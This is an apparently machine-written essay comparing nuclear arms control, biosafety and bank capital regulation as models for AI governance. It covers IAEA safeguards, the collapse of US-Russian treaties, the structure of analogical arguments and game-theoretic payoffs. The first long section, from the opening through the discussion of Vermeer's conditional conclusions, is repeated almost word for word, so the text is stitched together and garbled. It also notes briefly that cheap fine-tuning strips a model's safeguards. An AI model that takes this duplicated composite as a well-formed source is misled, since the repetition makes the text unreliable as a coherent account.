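# Arms control, biosafety and financial regulation as analogies for governing AI, and the conditions under which they succeed

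## The three regimes and what a comparison with them can show

AI governance is the laws, agreements and institutions through which governments and companies try to steer the development and use of artificial intelligence. Much of it does not exist yet, and people who propose new parts of it often start from an older regime for another dangerous activity. The most popular source is arms control, in which potential enemies agree to limit the weapons they build, hold, test or use. Others borrow from bank regulation or from biosafety, the practices and equipment that keep dangerous organisms from accidentally escaping a laboratory. In May 2023 Sam Altman, who runs the AI company OpenAI, pointed the US Senate to the founding of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) as a precedent. *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory*, by the historian Röhrlich, opens its discussion of the analogy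 with this episode. *AI and the A-bomb* (Klyman and Piliero, 2024) reports that the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, has proposed an AI counterpart to the IAEA.

None of these older regimes has worked completely. Whether any of them is a sensible model for governing AI depends on how it works and what made it succeed where it did.

### Nuclear weapons

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), which opened for signature in 1968, is meant to stop nuclear weapons from spreading to more states. The United States, Russia, Britain, France and China, which had all tested a weapon before 1967, may keep their arsenals but promise to negotiate towards disarmament. Every other member promises never to acquire a nuclear weapon and gains access to civilian nuclear technology in return. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003.

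The IAEA, founded in 1957, verifies compliance. Its "safeguards" rely on the fact that a bomb needs highly enriched uranium or plutonium, which a state can get only by enriching uranium, usually in centrifuges, or by separating plutonium from spent reactor fuel. States declare their nuclear material, and inspectors compare the declarations with what they count and measure on site. In 2024 the IAEA applied safeguards in 190 states and carried out more than 3,000 verification activities in the field. But Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024* lists three treaty members that had still not brought the required agreement into force, and India, Israel and Pakistan accept safeguards only on particular items and facilities. The agency cannot punish violators, but its board can refer a violation to the UN Security Council.

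The treaties between the United States and the Soviet Union (later Russia) aimed instead to limit the arsenals of two states that already had the weapons. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 abolished a class of ground-launched missiles, and New START, signed in 2010, limited each side to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads. Each side checked the other's compliance directly rather than through an agency, using its own satellites and sensors, known as national technical means, and, from the INF Treaty onward, inspectors on the other's territory.

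Little of this second structure remains. McNamara (2024), in *Nuclear Arms Control Policies and Safety in Artificial Intelligence*, recounts that the United States left the INF Treaty in 2019 and Russia suspended its part in New START in 2023. He also observes that the analogies became popular again just as the treaties were collapsing. New START has since expired. The Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026) reports that President Trump turned down a Russian offer to keep to the treaty's central limits for the time being, and that the summit of the American, Chinese and Russian leaders in Shenzhen in November 2026 produced a promise of dialogue but no negotiations. The NPT survives, but its members struggle to agree on anything new. Their review conference of May 2026 broke down over Iran, and Goodman (2026), in *The 11th NPT Review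 Conference ends with a whimper*, notes that single regional disputes also caused the 2015 and 2022 conferences to fail.

### Laboratories and biological weapons

Biology has two regimes, which are easy to confuse. One of them, laboratory containment rules, deals with accidents. These rules set requirements for ventilation, protective clothing, training and waste treatment, with stricter precautions for more dangerous organisms. They bind laboratories through national law, grant conditions, and the policies of each university or company. The institution's own biosafety committee usually checks compliance first, with funders or government inspectors providing a further check.

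Scientists wrote some of the best-known rules of this kind themselves. *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (Vermeer, 2024), a study for the research organisation RAND, describes how biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms in the early 1970s, and how some feared that a modified microbe might escape and cause cancer. Leading researchers voluntarily stopped the experiments in question. In 1975 about 140 people, including lawyers, journalists, officials and a Soviet delegation, met at Asilomar in California and agreed that the work should resume under specific restrictions, which US guidelines then adopted.

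The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, is an arms control treaty and does not cover accidents. It forbids states to develop, produce or stockpile biological agents for anything but peaceful purposes, and nearly every state belongs to it. It has no counterpart to the IAEA. Klyman and Piliero note that no global agency carries out inspections or enforcement under it. A member that suspects another of a violation can ask for consultations or complain to the Security Council.

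### Banks

A bank lends out money that it mostly owes to others. Its capital is the part that belongs to the owners, and losses fall on that part first. Suppose a bank has loans worth 100, financed with 92 from depositors and other lenders and 8 from the owners. If the loans lose 5 in value, the owners are poorer, but everyone else can still get their money back. If the loans lose 10, the bank owes more than it has. Depositors who suspect this will rush to withdraw their money, and the failure can spread to other banks that lent to this one. Preventing that spread is the main public reason for capital rules.

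Central banks and supervisors from the major financial centres negotiate minimum capital requirements in the Basel Committee. Its first accord, in 1988, set the minimum at 8 percent of a bank's assets, with riskier assets given more weight. The committee's standards bind private firms only once a country writes them into its own law. Supervisors also continually judge whether a firm is run soundly, and they can order changes even if it has broken no rule. They read a bank's internal reports, question its managers and run stress tests, which calculate its losses in an imagined recession. They can then order the bank to stop paying dividends or give up a line of business, whereas an IAEA inspector has no such power over a government.

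### How developers make a frontier model, and how others copy it

A frontier model is an AI model at or near the highest general capability reached so far. It is a very long calculation with a huge number of adjustable values, called weights, which start out random. Developers feed the model text and other data, have it predict the next fragment, and use an algorithm that shifts each weight slightly in the direction that would have improved the prediction. Repeating this across trillions of fragments occupies many thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. The chips and the amount of calculation done on them are both called compute. Further training, with human ratings and with tasks whose answers a computer can check, teaches the model to follow instructions and carry out work. The result is a file of weights, and anyone with the file and enough chips can run the model without repeating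 the training. A company that keeps the weights on its own servers can cut off a user, but it can't recall weights it has published. Klyman and Piliero add that a little further training, known as fine-tuning, can easily and cheaply remove a model's safeguards. Copying a model takes only storage and the chips to run it, whereas each additional nuclear weapon needs its own supply of fissile material, and this difference matters for everything below.

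### The form of the argument

An argument by analogy carries a conclusion from a source, the case we know, to a target, the case we want to know about. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) the bare form is that source and target are alike in certain respects, the source has a further feature, and so the target probably has it too. For borrowed regulation a fuller version is more useful:

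1. A mechanism worked in the source case.
2. It worked because of some feature F of that case.
3. AI has F, or something close enough to it.
4. So the mechanism should work for AI.

The argument from nuclear safeguards has four steps. Inspectors could track bomb programmes (step 1) because nobody can build a bomb without a scarce physical material that passes through large plants (step 2). Frontier models need large numbers of advanced chips, which come from very few factories (step 3). So inspectors could track frontier AI by tracking chips (step 4).

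This can go wrong at the second step. Perhaps most states did not build nuclear weapons because an ally protected them or because the weapons cost too much, and inspectors mainly confirmed decisions that governments had already made. In that case, an inspectorate for chips would copy the NPT's procedures without the conditions that kept states in compliance. Röhrlich gives some reason to worry about this when she writes that states adopted the instruments they were willing to accept rather than the most foolproof ones on offer.

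The analogy can also fail at the third step, if chips are not enough like uranium. Even if they are alike in the way that matters, some other difference may undo the benefit. The philosopher Mary Hesse, whose account the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes, therefore required that a causal relation connect the known similarities to the inferred one, and that no essential part of the causal explanation in the source case be known to fail in the target case. Model weights are the obvious candidate for such a failure because they can be copied, so monitoring the chips used for training does not control the number of copies in the way that monitoring nuclear material controls the number of bombs.

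Counting similarities doesn't settle any of this. Klyman and Piliero's chart lists ten things that nuclear weapons and AI share and ten that are true only of AI, but those totals are not useful until someone identifies which items affect the mechanism in question. For a mechanism that relies on inspectors finding data centres, it doesn't matter that AI "can resemble human intelligence", but it matters a great deal that AI is often openly available.

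### Three things that "it worked" can mean

The first step is also ambiguous. When people say that a regime worked, they may mean that the parties agreed on a rule, that they obeyed it, or that the harm did not happen. Some of these are true without the others more often than one might expect.

| Regime | Did the parties agree? | Did they obey? | Did the harm stay away? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-Proliferation Treaty | Yes, nearly all states | Mostly; Iraq, Libya and North Korea ran secret programmes while members | Largely; the weapons spread far more slowly than people feared |
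| US-Soviet treaties | Yes, until the last one lapsed in 2026 | Largely, with serious disputes near the end | No nuclear war |
| Laboratory containment | Yes, country by country | Unevenly | Partly; the SARS virus infected laboratory workers in three Asian cities in 2003 and 2004 |
| Biological Weapons Convention | Yes, nearly all states | The Soviet Union ran a vast secret weapons programme after joining | No known large-scale attack by a state |
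| Bank capital rules | Yes, through national law | Mostly | No; the crisis of 2008 |

The last two rows show that compliance with a rule does not always determine whether harm occurs. Northern Rock, the British lender whose depositors queued in the street in September 2007, had met its capital requirement. It failed because it depended on short-term borrowing that dried up, a risk the capital rule did not address. In the case of biological weapons, a superpower broke the rule on an enormous scale, but the harm still did not occur, for reasons that had little to do with compliance.

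Vermeer defines governance failure as a bad outcome that results from a breach of existing controls. That fits one of his own cases, the Chinese scientist who announced the first gene-edited babies in 2018 in violation of his country's regulations and later went to prison. But the definition leaves out Northern Rock, where harm occurred without a breach, and the Soviet programme, which breached the controls but led to no attack. Calling a regime "partly effective" is not very useful without saying on which of the three counts, because the remedies differ. Better inspectors do not help when parties will not agree, but they may be what is missing when parties agree and then cheat. If parties comply and the harm still occurs, the rule itself has to change.

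### What researchers have taken from the nuclear case

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) is the fullest survey of this literature. Hatz searched two large academic databases, a preprint server and the open web for works in English that combined nuclear terms with AI, screened titles, abstracts and introductions, and followed up reference lists. She kept the 43 works that were mainly about AI risk or governance, drew explicitly on the nuclear domain, engaged properly with a nuclear case and made a recommendation for AI. These criteria make sense for a review of lessons, but they favour writers who had already decided that there were lessons to find, so we cannot use the sample to estimate how many scholars considered the comparison and abandoned it.

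Hatz sorts the works into four groups by the problem they address. The first looks at the years around the first bomb, when physicists knew that it was possible and argued about secrecy. Ord, for example, takes Soviet espionage at Los Alamos as a reason not to put off AI safety work until just before powerful systems arrive, since rival teams would be close behind whatever the security. The second group treats AI as a problem of strategy between great powers. Stafford and colleagues combine a nuclear arms race with a patent race in one model and find that spending on safety can raise the overall risk, because it encourages the racers to deploy less mature systems sooner. The third group contains proposals for international institutions, very often an "IAEA for AI", along with many criticisms of that idea. The fourth is about domestic safety regulation and draws more on nuclear power plants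 than on bombs. It includes the proposal that developers, like reactor operators, should have to show that their risks stay below a set level before they proceed. Hatz finds this group quite optimistic that AI regulation can build on methods already tried elsewhere.

Her main claim is that the analogy has uses even if AI and nuclear weapons are not closely alike. It supplies concepts, such as "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", which Hendrycks and colleagues adapted from mutual assured destruction and in which each power refrains from racing to superintelligence because its rivals could sabotage the attempt. The analogy also supplies warnings, such as the failure of the Baruch Plan, the 1946 American proposal for international control of atomic energy, which the Soviet Union saw as a way to lock in a US lead. Finally, it widens the range of policies people will discuss, since serious statesmen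 once considered giving up national control of their most powerful technology.

The claim holds for concepts, which do not have to predict anything. Pietsch, in *A causal approach to analogy*, separates conceptual from predictive analogies. "Deterrence" can describe a standoff over data centres even if the standoff turns out to be unstable. The claim is harder to defend for warnings. "This worked for uranium and will not work for software" does rely on a difference, as Hatz says. But "the Baruch Plan failed, so a plan that locks in one country's lead in AI will fail" is a prediction, with the same four steps as any other and the same need for a shared cause. It is a fairly good prediction, since suspicion of a rival's advantage does not depend much on the technology.

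Vermeer avoids some of these difficulties by comparing AI with several technologies at once. He chose nuclear technology, the Internet, encryption and genetic engineering because influential people had already proposed them as models and because they differ from one another. He asked whether each carried serious security or safety risks, was dual-use (having both peaceful and harmful or military uses), was a hard field to enter, and involved physical assets that someone could control. Nuclear technology has all four features. Encryption is risky and dual-use, but it is easy to enter the field and hard to control it through physical assets. Vermeer treats it as a cautionary tale. The US government classed strong encryption as a munition and restricted its export, but motivated users abroad obtained it anyway. American software firms lost sales, and the deliberately weakened "export-grade"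 versions left security holes that people were still finding decades later.

Vermeer's conclusions are conditional. If AI is dangerous, expensive to build and dependent on controllable hardware, elements of the nuclear model may fit. If it poses little risk, light, privately led governance like the Internet's will be enough. If it is dangerous and cheap to build, Vermeer would look to genetic engineering, with its shared professional norms and trusted scientific bodies, and would be wary of repeating the encryption controls. I think this is the right form for such an argument because it makes feature F explicit.

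## The three regimes and what a comparison with them can show

AI governance consists of the laws, agreements and institutions through which governments and companies try to steer the development and use of artificial intelligence. Much of it does not exist yet, and people who propose new parts often start from an older regime for another dangerous activity. The most popular source is arms control, meaning agreements between potential enemies to limit the weapons they build, hold, test or use. Others borrow from biosafety, the practices and equipment that keep dangerous organisms from escaping a laboratory by accident, or from the regulation of banks. In May 2023 Sam Altman, who runs the AI company OpenAI, cited the founding of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) as a precedent before the US Senate. *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory*, by the historian Röhrlich, starts from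 this episode. *AI and the A-bomb* (Klyman and Piliero, 2024) reports that the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, has proposed an AI counterpart to the IAEA.

None of these older regimes has worked completely. Whether any of them is a sensible model for governing AI depends on how it operates and what made it work where it did.

### Nuclear weapons

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), which opened for signature in 1968, aims to stop nuclear weapons from spreading to more states. The five members that had tested a weapon before 1967 (the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China) may keep their arsenals but promise to negotiate towards disarmament. Every other member promises never to acquire a nuclear weapon and gains access to civilian nuclear technology in return. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003.

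The IAEA, founded in 1957, checks compliance through a system of "safeguards". The system relies on the physical fact that a bomb needs highly enriched uranium or plutonium, which a state can make only by enriching uranium, usually in centrifuges, or by separating plutonium from spent reactor fuel. States declare their nuclear material, and inspectors compare the declarations with what they count and measure on site. In 2024 the IAEA applied safeguards in 190 states and carried out more than 3,000 verification activities in the field. Coverage has gaps. Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024* reports that three treaty members had still not brought the required agreement into force, and India, Israel and Pakistan accept safeguards only on particular items and facilities. The agency cannot punish violations, but its board can refer them to the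 UN Security Council.

The treaties between the United States and the Soviet Union (later Russia) aimed instead to limit the arsenals of two states that already had the weapons. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 eliminated a class of ground-launched missiles, and New START, of 2010, limited each side to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads. No outside agency verified compliance. Each side monitored the other with its own satellites and sensors, known as national technical means, and, from the INF Treaty onward, with on-site inspectors.

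Little of this bilateral structure remains. The United States left the INF Treaty in 2019 and Russia suspended its part in New START in 2023. McNamara (2024) describes both events in *Nuclear Arms Control Policies and Safety in Artificial Intelligence* and observes that the analogies became popular again as the treaties were collapsing. New START has since expired. According to the Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026), President Trump turned down a Russian offer to keep to its central limits in the meantime, and the summit of the American, Chinese and Russian leaders in Shenzhen in November 2026 produced a promise of dialogue but no negotiations. The NPT survives, but its members struggle to agree on anything new. Their review conference of May 2026 broke down over Iran, and single regional disputes also caused the conferences of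 2015 and 2022 to fail (Goodman, 2026, *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*).

### Laboratories and biological weapons

Biology has two regimes that are easily confused. One, laboratory containment rules, deals with accidents. These rules set requirements for ventilation, protective clothing, training and waste treatment, with stricter precautions for more dangerous organisms. They bind laboratories through national law, grant conditions, and the policies of each university or company. The institution's own biosafety committee usually makes the first check, and funders or government inspectors provide a second.

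Scientists wrote some of the best-known biosafety rules themselves, as Vermeer (2024) describes in *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, a study for the research organisation RAND. In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms, and some feared that a modified microbe might escape and cause cancer. Leading researchers voluntarily stopped the experiments in question. In 1975 about 140 people, including lawyers, journalists, officials and a Soviet delegation, met at Asilomar in California and agreed that the work should resume under specific restrictions, which US guidelines then adopted.

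The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, is an arms control treaty and does not cover accidents. It forbids states to develop, produce or stockpile biological agents for anything but peaceful purposes, and nearly every state belongs to it. It has no counterpart to the IAEA. Klyman and Piliero note that no global agency carries out inspections or enforcement under the convention. A member that suspects another of violating it can ask for consultations or complain to the Security Council.

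### Banks

A bank lends out money that it mostly owes to others. Its capital is the part that belongs to the owners, and losses fall on that part first. Suppose a bank has loans worth 100, with 92 financed by depositors and other lenders and 8 by the owners. If the loans lose 5 in value, the owners bear the loss and everyone else can still be repaid. If the loans lose 10, the bank owes more than it has. Depositors who suspect this will rush to withdraw their money, and the failure can spread to other banks that lent to this one. Preventing that spread is the main public reason for capital rules.

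Central banks and supervisors from the major financial centres negotiate the minimum capital requirement in the Basel Committee. Its first accord, in 1988, set the requirement at 8 percent of a bank's assets, with riskier assets counting for more. The committee's standards bind private firms only once each country writes them into its own rules. Supervisors also judge continually whether managers run a firm soundly, and can order changes even where the firm broke no rule. They read a bank's internal reports, question its managers and run stress tests, which estimate its losses in an imagined recession. They can then tell the bank to stop paying dividends or to shed a line of business, a kind of power that IAEA inspectors do not have over governments.

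### How developers make a frontier model, and how others copy it

A frontier model is an AI model at or near the highest general capability so far. It is a very long calculation with a huge number of adjustable values, called weights, which start out random. Developers feed the model text and other data, have it predict the next fragment, and use an algorithm to shift each weight slightly in the direction that would have improved the prediction. Repeating this across trillions of fragments occupies many thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. Both the chips and the amount of calculation they perform are usually called compute. Developers then train the model further, using human ratings and tasks whose answers a computer can check, so that it follows instructions and carries out work.

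A trained model is a file of weights, and anyone with the file and enough chips can run it without repeating the training. A company can cut off a user while the weights stay on its own servers, but it cannot recall them once it has published them. Klyman and Piliero add that a little fine-tuning (further training) removes a model's safeguards easily and cheaply. Copying a model takes only storage and the chips to run it, whereas each additional nuclear bomb requires more fissile material.

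### The form of the argument

An argument by analogy carries a conclusion from a source, the case we know, to a target, the case we want to know about. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) the bare form is that source and target are alike in certain respects, the source has a further feature, and so the target plausibly has it too. For borrowed regulation a fuller version is more useful:

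1. A mechanism worked in the source case.
2. It worked because of some feature F of that case.
3. AI has F, or something close enough to it.
4. So the mechanism should work for AI.

Nuclear safeguards illustrate the four steps. Inspectors could track bomb programmes (step 1) because nobody can build a bomb without a scarce material that passes through large plants (step 2). Frontier models need large numbers of advanced chips, which come from very few factories (step 3). So inspectors who track chips could track frontier AI (step 4).

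The causal claim in step 2 could be wrong. Perhaps most states went without nuclear weapons because an ally protected them or because the weapons cost too much, and inspectors mainly confirmed a decision that governments had already made. In that case, an inspectorate for chips would copy the NPT's procedures without the conditions that made the treaty hold. Röhrlich gives some reason to worry about this, writing that states adopted the instruments they were willing to accept rather than the most foolproof ones on offer.

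It can also go wrong at step 3, if chips are not enough like uranium. Even if they are alike in the relevant way, some other difference may undo the benefit. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Mary Hesse required that the known similarities be causally related to the inferred one, and that no essential part of the causal explanation in the source case be known to fail in the target case. The copying of weights is the obvious candidate for such a failure, because controlling training chips does not limit the number of copies in the way that controlling fissile material limits the number of bombs.

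Counting similarities and differences does not settle any of this, because only some of them bear on the mechanism in question. Klyman and Piliero's chart lists ten features that nuclear weapons and AI share and ten that are true of AI alone. It matters a great deal that AI is often openly available, but the fact that it can resemble human intelligence has no bearing on whether inspectors can find a data centre.

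### Three things that "it worked" can mean

Step 1 is also ambiguous. When people say that a regime worked, they may mean that the parties agreed on a rule, that they obeyed it, or that the harm did not happen. Some of these happen without the others more often than one might expect.

| Regime | Did the parties agree? | Did they obey? | Did the harm stay away? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-Proliferation Treaty | Yes, nearly all states | Mostly; Iraq, Libya and North Korea ran secret programmes while members | Largely; the weapons spread far more slowly than people feared |
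| US-Soviet treaties | Yes, until the last one lapsed in 2026 | Largely, with serious disputes near the end | No nuclear war |
| Laboratory containment | Yes, country by country | Unevenly | Partly; the SARS virus infected laboratory workers in three Asian cities in 2003 and 2004 |
| Biological Weapons Convention | Yes, nearly all states | The Soviet Union ran a vast secret weapons programme after joining | No known large-scale attack by a state |
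| Bank capital rules | Yes, through national law | Mostly | No; the crisis of 2008 |

Northern Rock, the British lender whose depositors queued in the street in September 2007, had met its capital requirement. It failed because it could no longer get the short-term loans it depended on, a risk the capital rule did not address. The Soviet Union, by contrast, broke the ban on biological weapons on an enormous scale, yet the harm the ban was meant to prevent did not occur, for reasons that had little to do with compliance.

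Vermeer defines governance failure as a bad outcome that results from a breach of the existing controls. This fits one of his own cases well, that of the Chinese scientist who announced the first gene-edited babies in 2018 in violation of his country's regulations and later went to prison. But the definition excludes Northern Rock, where harm occurred without a breach, and the Soviet programme, which breached the controls but led to no attack. A report that calls a regime "partly effective" should specify whether it fell short on agreement, compliance or preventing harm, because the remedies differ. Better inspectors may be what is missing where parties agree and then cheat, but they don't help where parties will not agree. Where parties comply and harm occurs anyway, the rule itself has to change.

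### What researchers have taken from the older cases

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) is the fullest survey of the nuclear comparison. Hatz searched two large academic databases, a preprint server and the open web for works in English that combined nuclear terms with AI, screened titles, abstracts and introductions, and followed up reference lists. She included works that were mainly about AI risk or governance and drew explicitly on the nuclear domain. She excluded those that discussed the analogy without engaging properly with a nuclear case, and those that made no recommendation for AI, which left forty-three. These criteria make sense for a review of lessons, but they favour writers who had already decided that there were lessons to find, so the sample cannot be used to estimate how many scholars considered the comparison and gave up on it.

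Hatz sorts the works by the problem they address. One group draws on the years around the first bomb, when physicists knew that it was possible and argued about secrecy. Ord, for example, argues from Soviet espionage against the Manhattan Project that AI safety work should not wait until just before powerful systems arrive, since rival teams would be close behind however good the security. Another group treats AI as a problem of strategy between great powers. Stafford and colleagues combine a nuclear arms race with a patent race in one model and find that investment in safety can raise the overall risk, because it encourages the racers to deploy less mature systems sooner. Other writers design international institutions, often an "IAEA for AI", though the sample also includes many critics of that idea. The rest deal with domestic safety regulation and draw more on nuclear power plants than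 on bombs. One proposal would require developers to show that certain risks stay below a set level, as reactor operators do. Hatz finds the writers in this last group quite optimistic that AI regulation can build on methods already tried elsewhere.

Her main claim is that the analogy can be useful even if AI and nuclear weapons are not closely alike. First, it supplies concepts. Hendrycks and colleagues adapt mutual assured destruction, the Cold War standoff in which any attacker would itself be destroyed, into "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", in which each power refrains from racing to build superintelligence because its rivals could sabotage the attempt. Second, it supplies warnings, such as the failure of the Baruch Plan, the 1946 American proposal for international control of atomic energy, which the Soviet Union saw as a way to lock in a US lead. Third, it widens the range of policies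 people are prepared to discuss, since serious statesmen once considered giving up national control of the most powerful technology they had.

The claim holds for concepts. Pietsch's *A causal approach to analogy* separates conceptual from predictive analogies, and a concept does not have to predict anything. One can use "deterrence" to describe a standoff over data centres and then find that the standoff is unstable. The claim is harder to defend for warnings. "This worked for uranium and will not work for software" does rely on a difference, as Hatz says. But "the Baruch Plan failed, so a plan that locks in one country's lead in AI will fail" is a prediction, with the same four steps as any other and the same need for a shared cause. It is a fairly good prediction, because suspicion of a rival's advantage does not depend much on the technology.

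Vermeer avoids some of these difficulties by comparing AI with several technologies at once. He chose nuclear technology, the Internet, encryption and genetic engineering because influential people had already proposed them as models and because they differ from one another. He asked whether each posed serious security or safety risks, was dual-use (having both peaceful and harmful or military uses), was a hard field to enter, and involved physical assets that someone could control. Nuclear technology meets all four criteria. Encryption is risky and dual-use, but it is easy to enter and hard to control through physical assets, and Vermeer treats it as a cautionary tale. The US government classed strong encryption as a munition and restricted its export. Motivated users obtained it anyway, American software firms lost sales, and the weak "export-grade" versions left security holes that people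 were still finding decades later.

Vermeer's conclusions are conditional. If AI is dangerous, expensive to build and dependent on controllable hardware, elements of the nuclear model may fit. If it poses little risk, light, privately led governance like the Internet's may be enough. If it is dangerous and cheap to build, Vermeer would look to genetic engineering, with its shared professional norms and trusted scientific bodies, and would be wary of repeating the encryption controls. These conditionals are better than a flat "AI is like X" because they state feature F explicitly, so the reader can check it.

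### The general-purpose objection

*Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025), a guest commentary in AI Frontiers, argues that the nuclear comparison is fundamentally flawed. AI is a general-purpose technology and not itself a weapon, whereas the most consequential use of nuclear fission is one. A single crude bomb transforms a state's position, while the advantage from AI grows gradually. Most importantly, AI has no input that a group of states can reliably deny to everyone else. The commentary describes the non-proliferation regime as essentially an export cartel, which works only if its members control something that outsiders cannot get without them. Plutonium and enriched uranium meet that condition. Advanced chips do not meet it reliably, even though one Taiwanese company makes most of them on machines from one Dutch supplier. Smugglers have moved them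 to China in quantity, Chinese firms have a strong incentive to catch up, and better algorithms get more out of fewer chips. The commentary prefers to model AI governance on bodies such as the US Food and Drug Administration and the International Civil Aviation Organization.

Hatz grants most of the differences but replies that critics overlook the uses of analogy that do not depend on likeness. That reply defends borrowing a concept, but not the works in her own sample that the commentary targets, which borrow a mechanism by applying input controls from uranium to chips. Sastry and colleagues, whom Hatz cites as the main case, argue that hardware is tangible and comes from a concentrated supply chain, but they also admit that chips give off no radiation for a detector to find and that the release of weights has no nuclear parallel. Only evidence about chips can settle whether they are right.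 Hatz also does not answer the commentary's complaint that work on an "IAEA for AI" takes effort away from standards for particular products and weapons. Widening the policy imagination does not help if it leads to useless policies.

The objection also goes too far. Generality alone does not rule out a nuclear-style control. Nuclear physics has uses in medicine, industry and power generation, and the IAEA polices only a few materials and processes within it. A limit on the largest training runs could likewise leave most AI alone. The lack of an excludable input is a more serious problem, but AI Frontiers concedes that export controls provide a window of time, which is less than the NPT offers but might still be useful to a government. The aviation and drug agencies are also analogies and have to pass the same four steps. The commentary also accepts that superintelligence, if it came, might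 give its creator a lasting first-mover advantage, which is the situation Hendrycks and colleagues have in mind. The two sides therefore disagree partly about which kind of AI they expect to be governed, and Vermeer's conditionals allow for either.

Evidence is scarce on all sides of this debate. There has been only one nuclear age, and Hatz reports warnings from several of its historians that a single case cannot show what would have happened otherwise. President Kennedy feared that 15, 20 or 25 states might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, but by Vermeer's count only ten have ever had them, including South Africa, which dismantled its arsenal. Kennedy's forecast cannot establish what would have happened without the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and alliances, expense and lack of interest could account for some of the difference between his forecast and the actual number. Biosafety and financial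 regulation add cases, but these are not independent, since many of the same governments set up all three regimes within a few decades of each other.

Comparing regimes can help a little to explain why they succeed or fail, provided we account for their other differences. The NPT and the Biological Weapons Convention date from almost the same years and had the same superpower sponsors. Only the NPT came with inspectors, and the Soviet Union cheated on a large scale under the Biological Weapons Convention. This is weak evidence for inspection, though, because the NPT let the Soviet Union keep its nuclear weapons, so it had nothing comparable to hide.

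## Shared interest: why rivals and firms accept limits

The Non-Proliferation Treaty let the Soviet Union keep its nuclear weapons, which is one reason Moscow could sponsor it. Parties accept a limit, and keep accepting it, only if each would rather everyone held back than everyone raced. This shared interest is a weak condition, because a state can meet it and still like best of all to race while its rival holds back. Such states need a much stronger agreement than states that would willingly hold back as long as their rivals did.

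### Two games that differ in one number

Suppose A and B each choose between restraint and racing. Each cell gives A's payoff and then B's, and higher numbers are better.

| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A restrains | 3, 3 | 0, T |
| A races | T, 0 | 1, 1 |

T, the temptation, is the payoff from racing alone. If T is 4, this is a prisoner's dilemma. A gains by racing whatever B does (4 instead of 3 if B restrains, 1 instead of 0 if B races). The same is true for B, so both race and end up with 1, although both would prefer 3. If T is 2, this is an assurance game. A wants to restrain if B restrains and to race if B races, and the danger is mistrust. If A believes that B will restrain with probability *p*, A's average payoff is 3*p* from restraining and 2*p* + (1 − *p*) from racing, so A should restrain if *p* is above one half.

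In an assurance game, an agreement mainly has to make each side's intentions believable, and a clear rule with a little openness may be enough. In a prisoner's dilemma, a promise alone is worthless, so the agreement needs a way to detect cheating and a penalty for it. The penalty can be the end of cooperation. Suppose the game repeats every year, a payoff next year counts for a fraction *d* of the same payoff now, and both sides race forever once a violation is detected. If detection takes *k* years, cheating brings no gain as long as *d*^*k* is at least 1/3. This means *d* must be at least 0.33 if detection takes one year and about 0.69 if it takes three.

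The calculation assumes that each side can penalize the other later for racing. If racing alone for a while wins a lead that the other side can never make up, the other side can't impose the penalty, and repetition does not help. The prospects for agreement are worse than in either game when a party prefers a mutual race to mutual restraint, because that party has no reason to sign anything, however good the inspectors are.

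### From the Baruch Plan to the Non-Proliferation Treaty

The Soviet Union was probably in that position in 1946. Bernard Baruch presented the American plan to a United Nations commission that June. Under the plan, an international authority would own or manage every dangerous stage of atomic energy, from the uranium mines onward, and no great power could veto the punishment of a violator. The United States would stop making bombs and give up the few it had, but only once the controls were working. In the meantime, the Soviet Union would have had to open its territory to foreigners and reveal its uranium deposits. Even after giving up its last bomb, the United States would have had engineers who knew how to build another, while the Soviet Union would never have tested one.

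The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the reverse order, in which states would ban the weapons, destroy existing ones within three months, and discuss controls afterwards. Neither side would move first, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949. Historians disagree about whether other terms could have succeeded, since Stalin had ordered a full-scale bomb programme in August 1945. But better inspections would not have saved the plan, because Moscow objected to the position it would have been left in.

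By 1968 that objection was much weaker. The Soviet Union could destroy the United States in retaliation for an attack and was approaching parity in long-range missiles, so a treaty barring new nuclear states would no longer lock in an American lead. Both governments also feared that more countries would get the bomb. Moscow worried above all about West Germany, and the negotiations moved faster once Washington dropped a plan for a NATO nuclear fleet with West German participation.

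The superpowers were mostly limiting other states, however, and had to offer them something in return. Those states got civilian nuclear technology, disarmament talks and a treaty that initially ran for 25 years rather than indefinitely. Many states without the bomb also had their own reason to join. A government that wants nuclear weapons only if its neighbour has them is in an assurance game, and it benefits greatly from a treaty that binds the neighbour. India, which did not sign, was in a different position because China had tested a bomb in 1964 and would keep its arsenal under the treaty.

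### Wanting a limit and being able to keep it

Shared interest can bring parties to negotiate a limit, but they can still fail to keep it. Scharre and Lamberth (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control*, separate the desirability of arms control from its feasibility. Desirability weighs a weapon's military value against its "perceived horribleness", which covers cruel injuries, harm to civilians, instability in a crisis and disruption of the political order. Feasibility depends on whether states can agree on a clear limit, whether their forces can comply with it, whether each side can see what the other is doing, and how many states have to join. Earlier bans on similar weapons also make arms control more feasible.

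They illustrate desirability by contrasting nuclear and chemical weapons. Nuclear weapons are far more horrible, but they are so effective that their owners have refused to give them up. Gas has some military value because it forces the enemy to fight in masks, which restrict breathing and vision and spoil soldiers' aim. But most states have judged that this advantage does not outweigh the suffering gas causes and the risk of retaliation.

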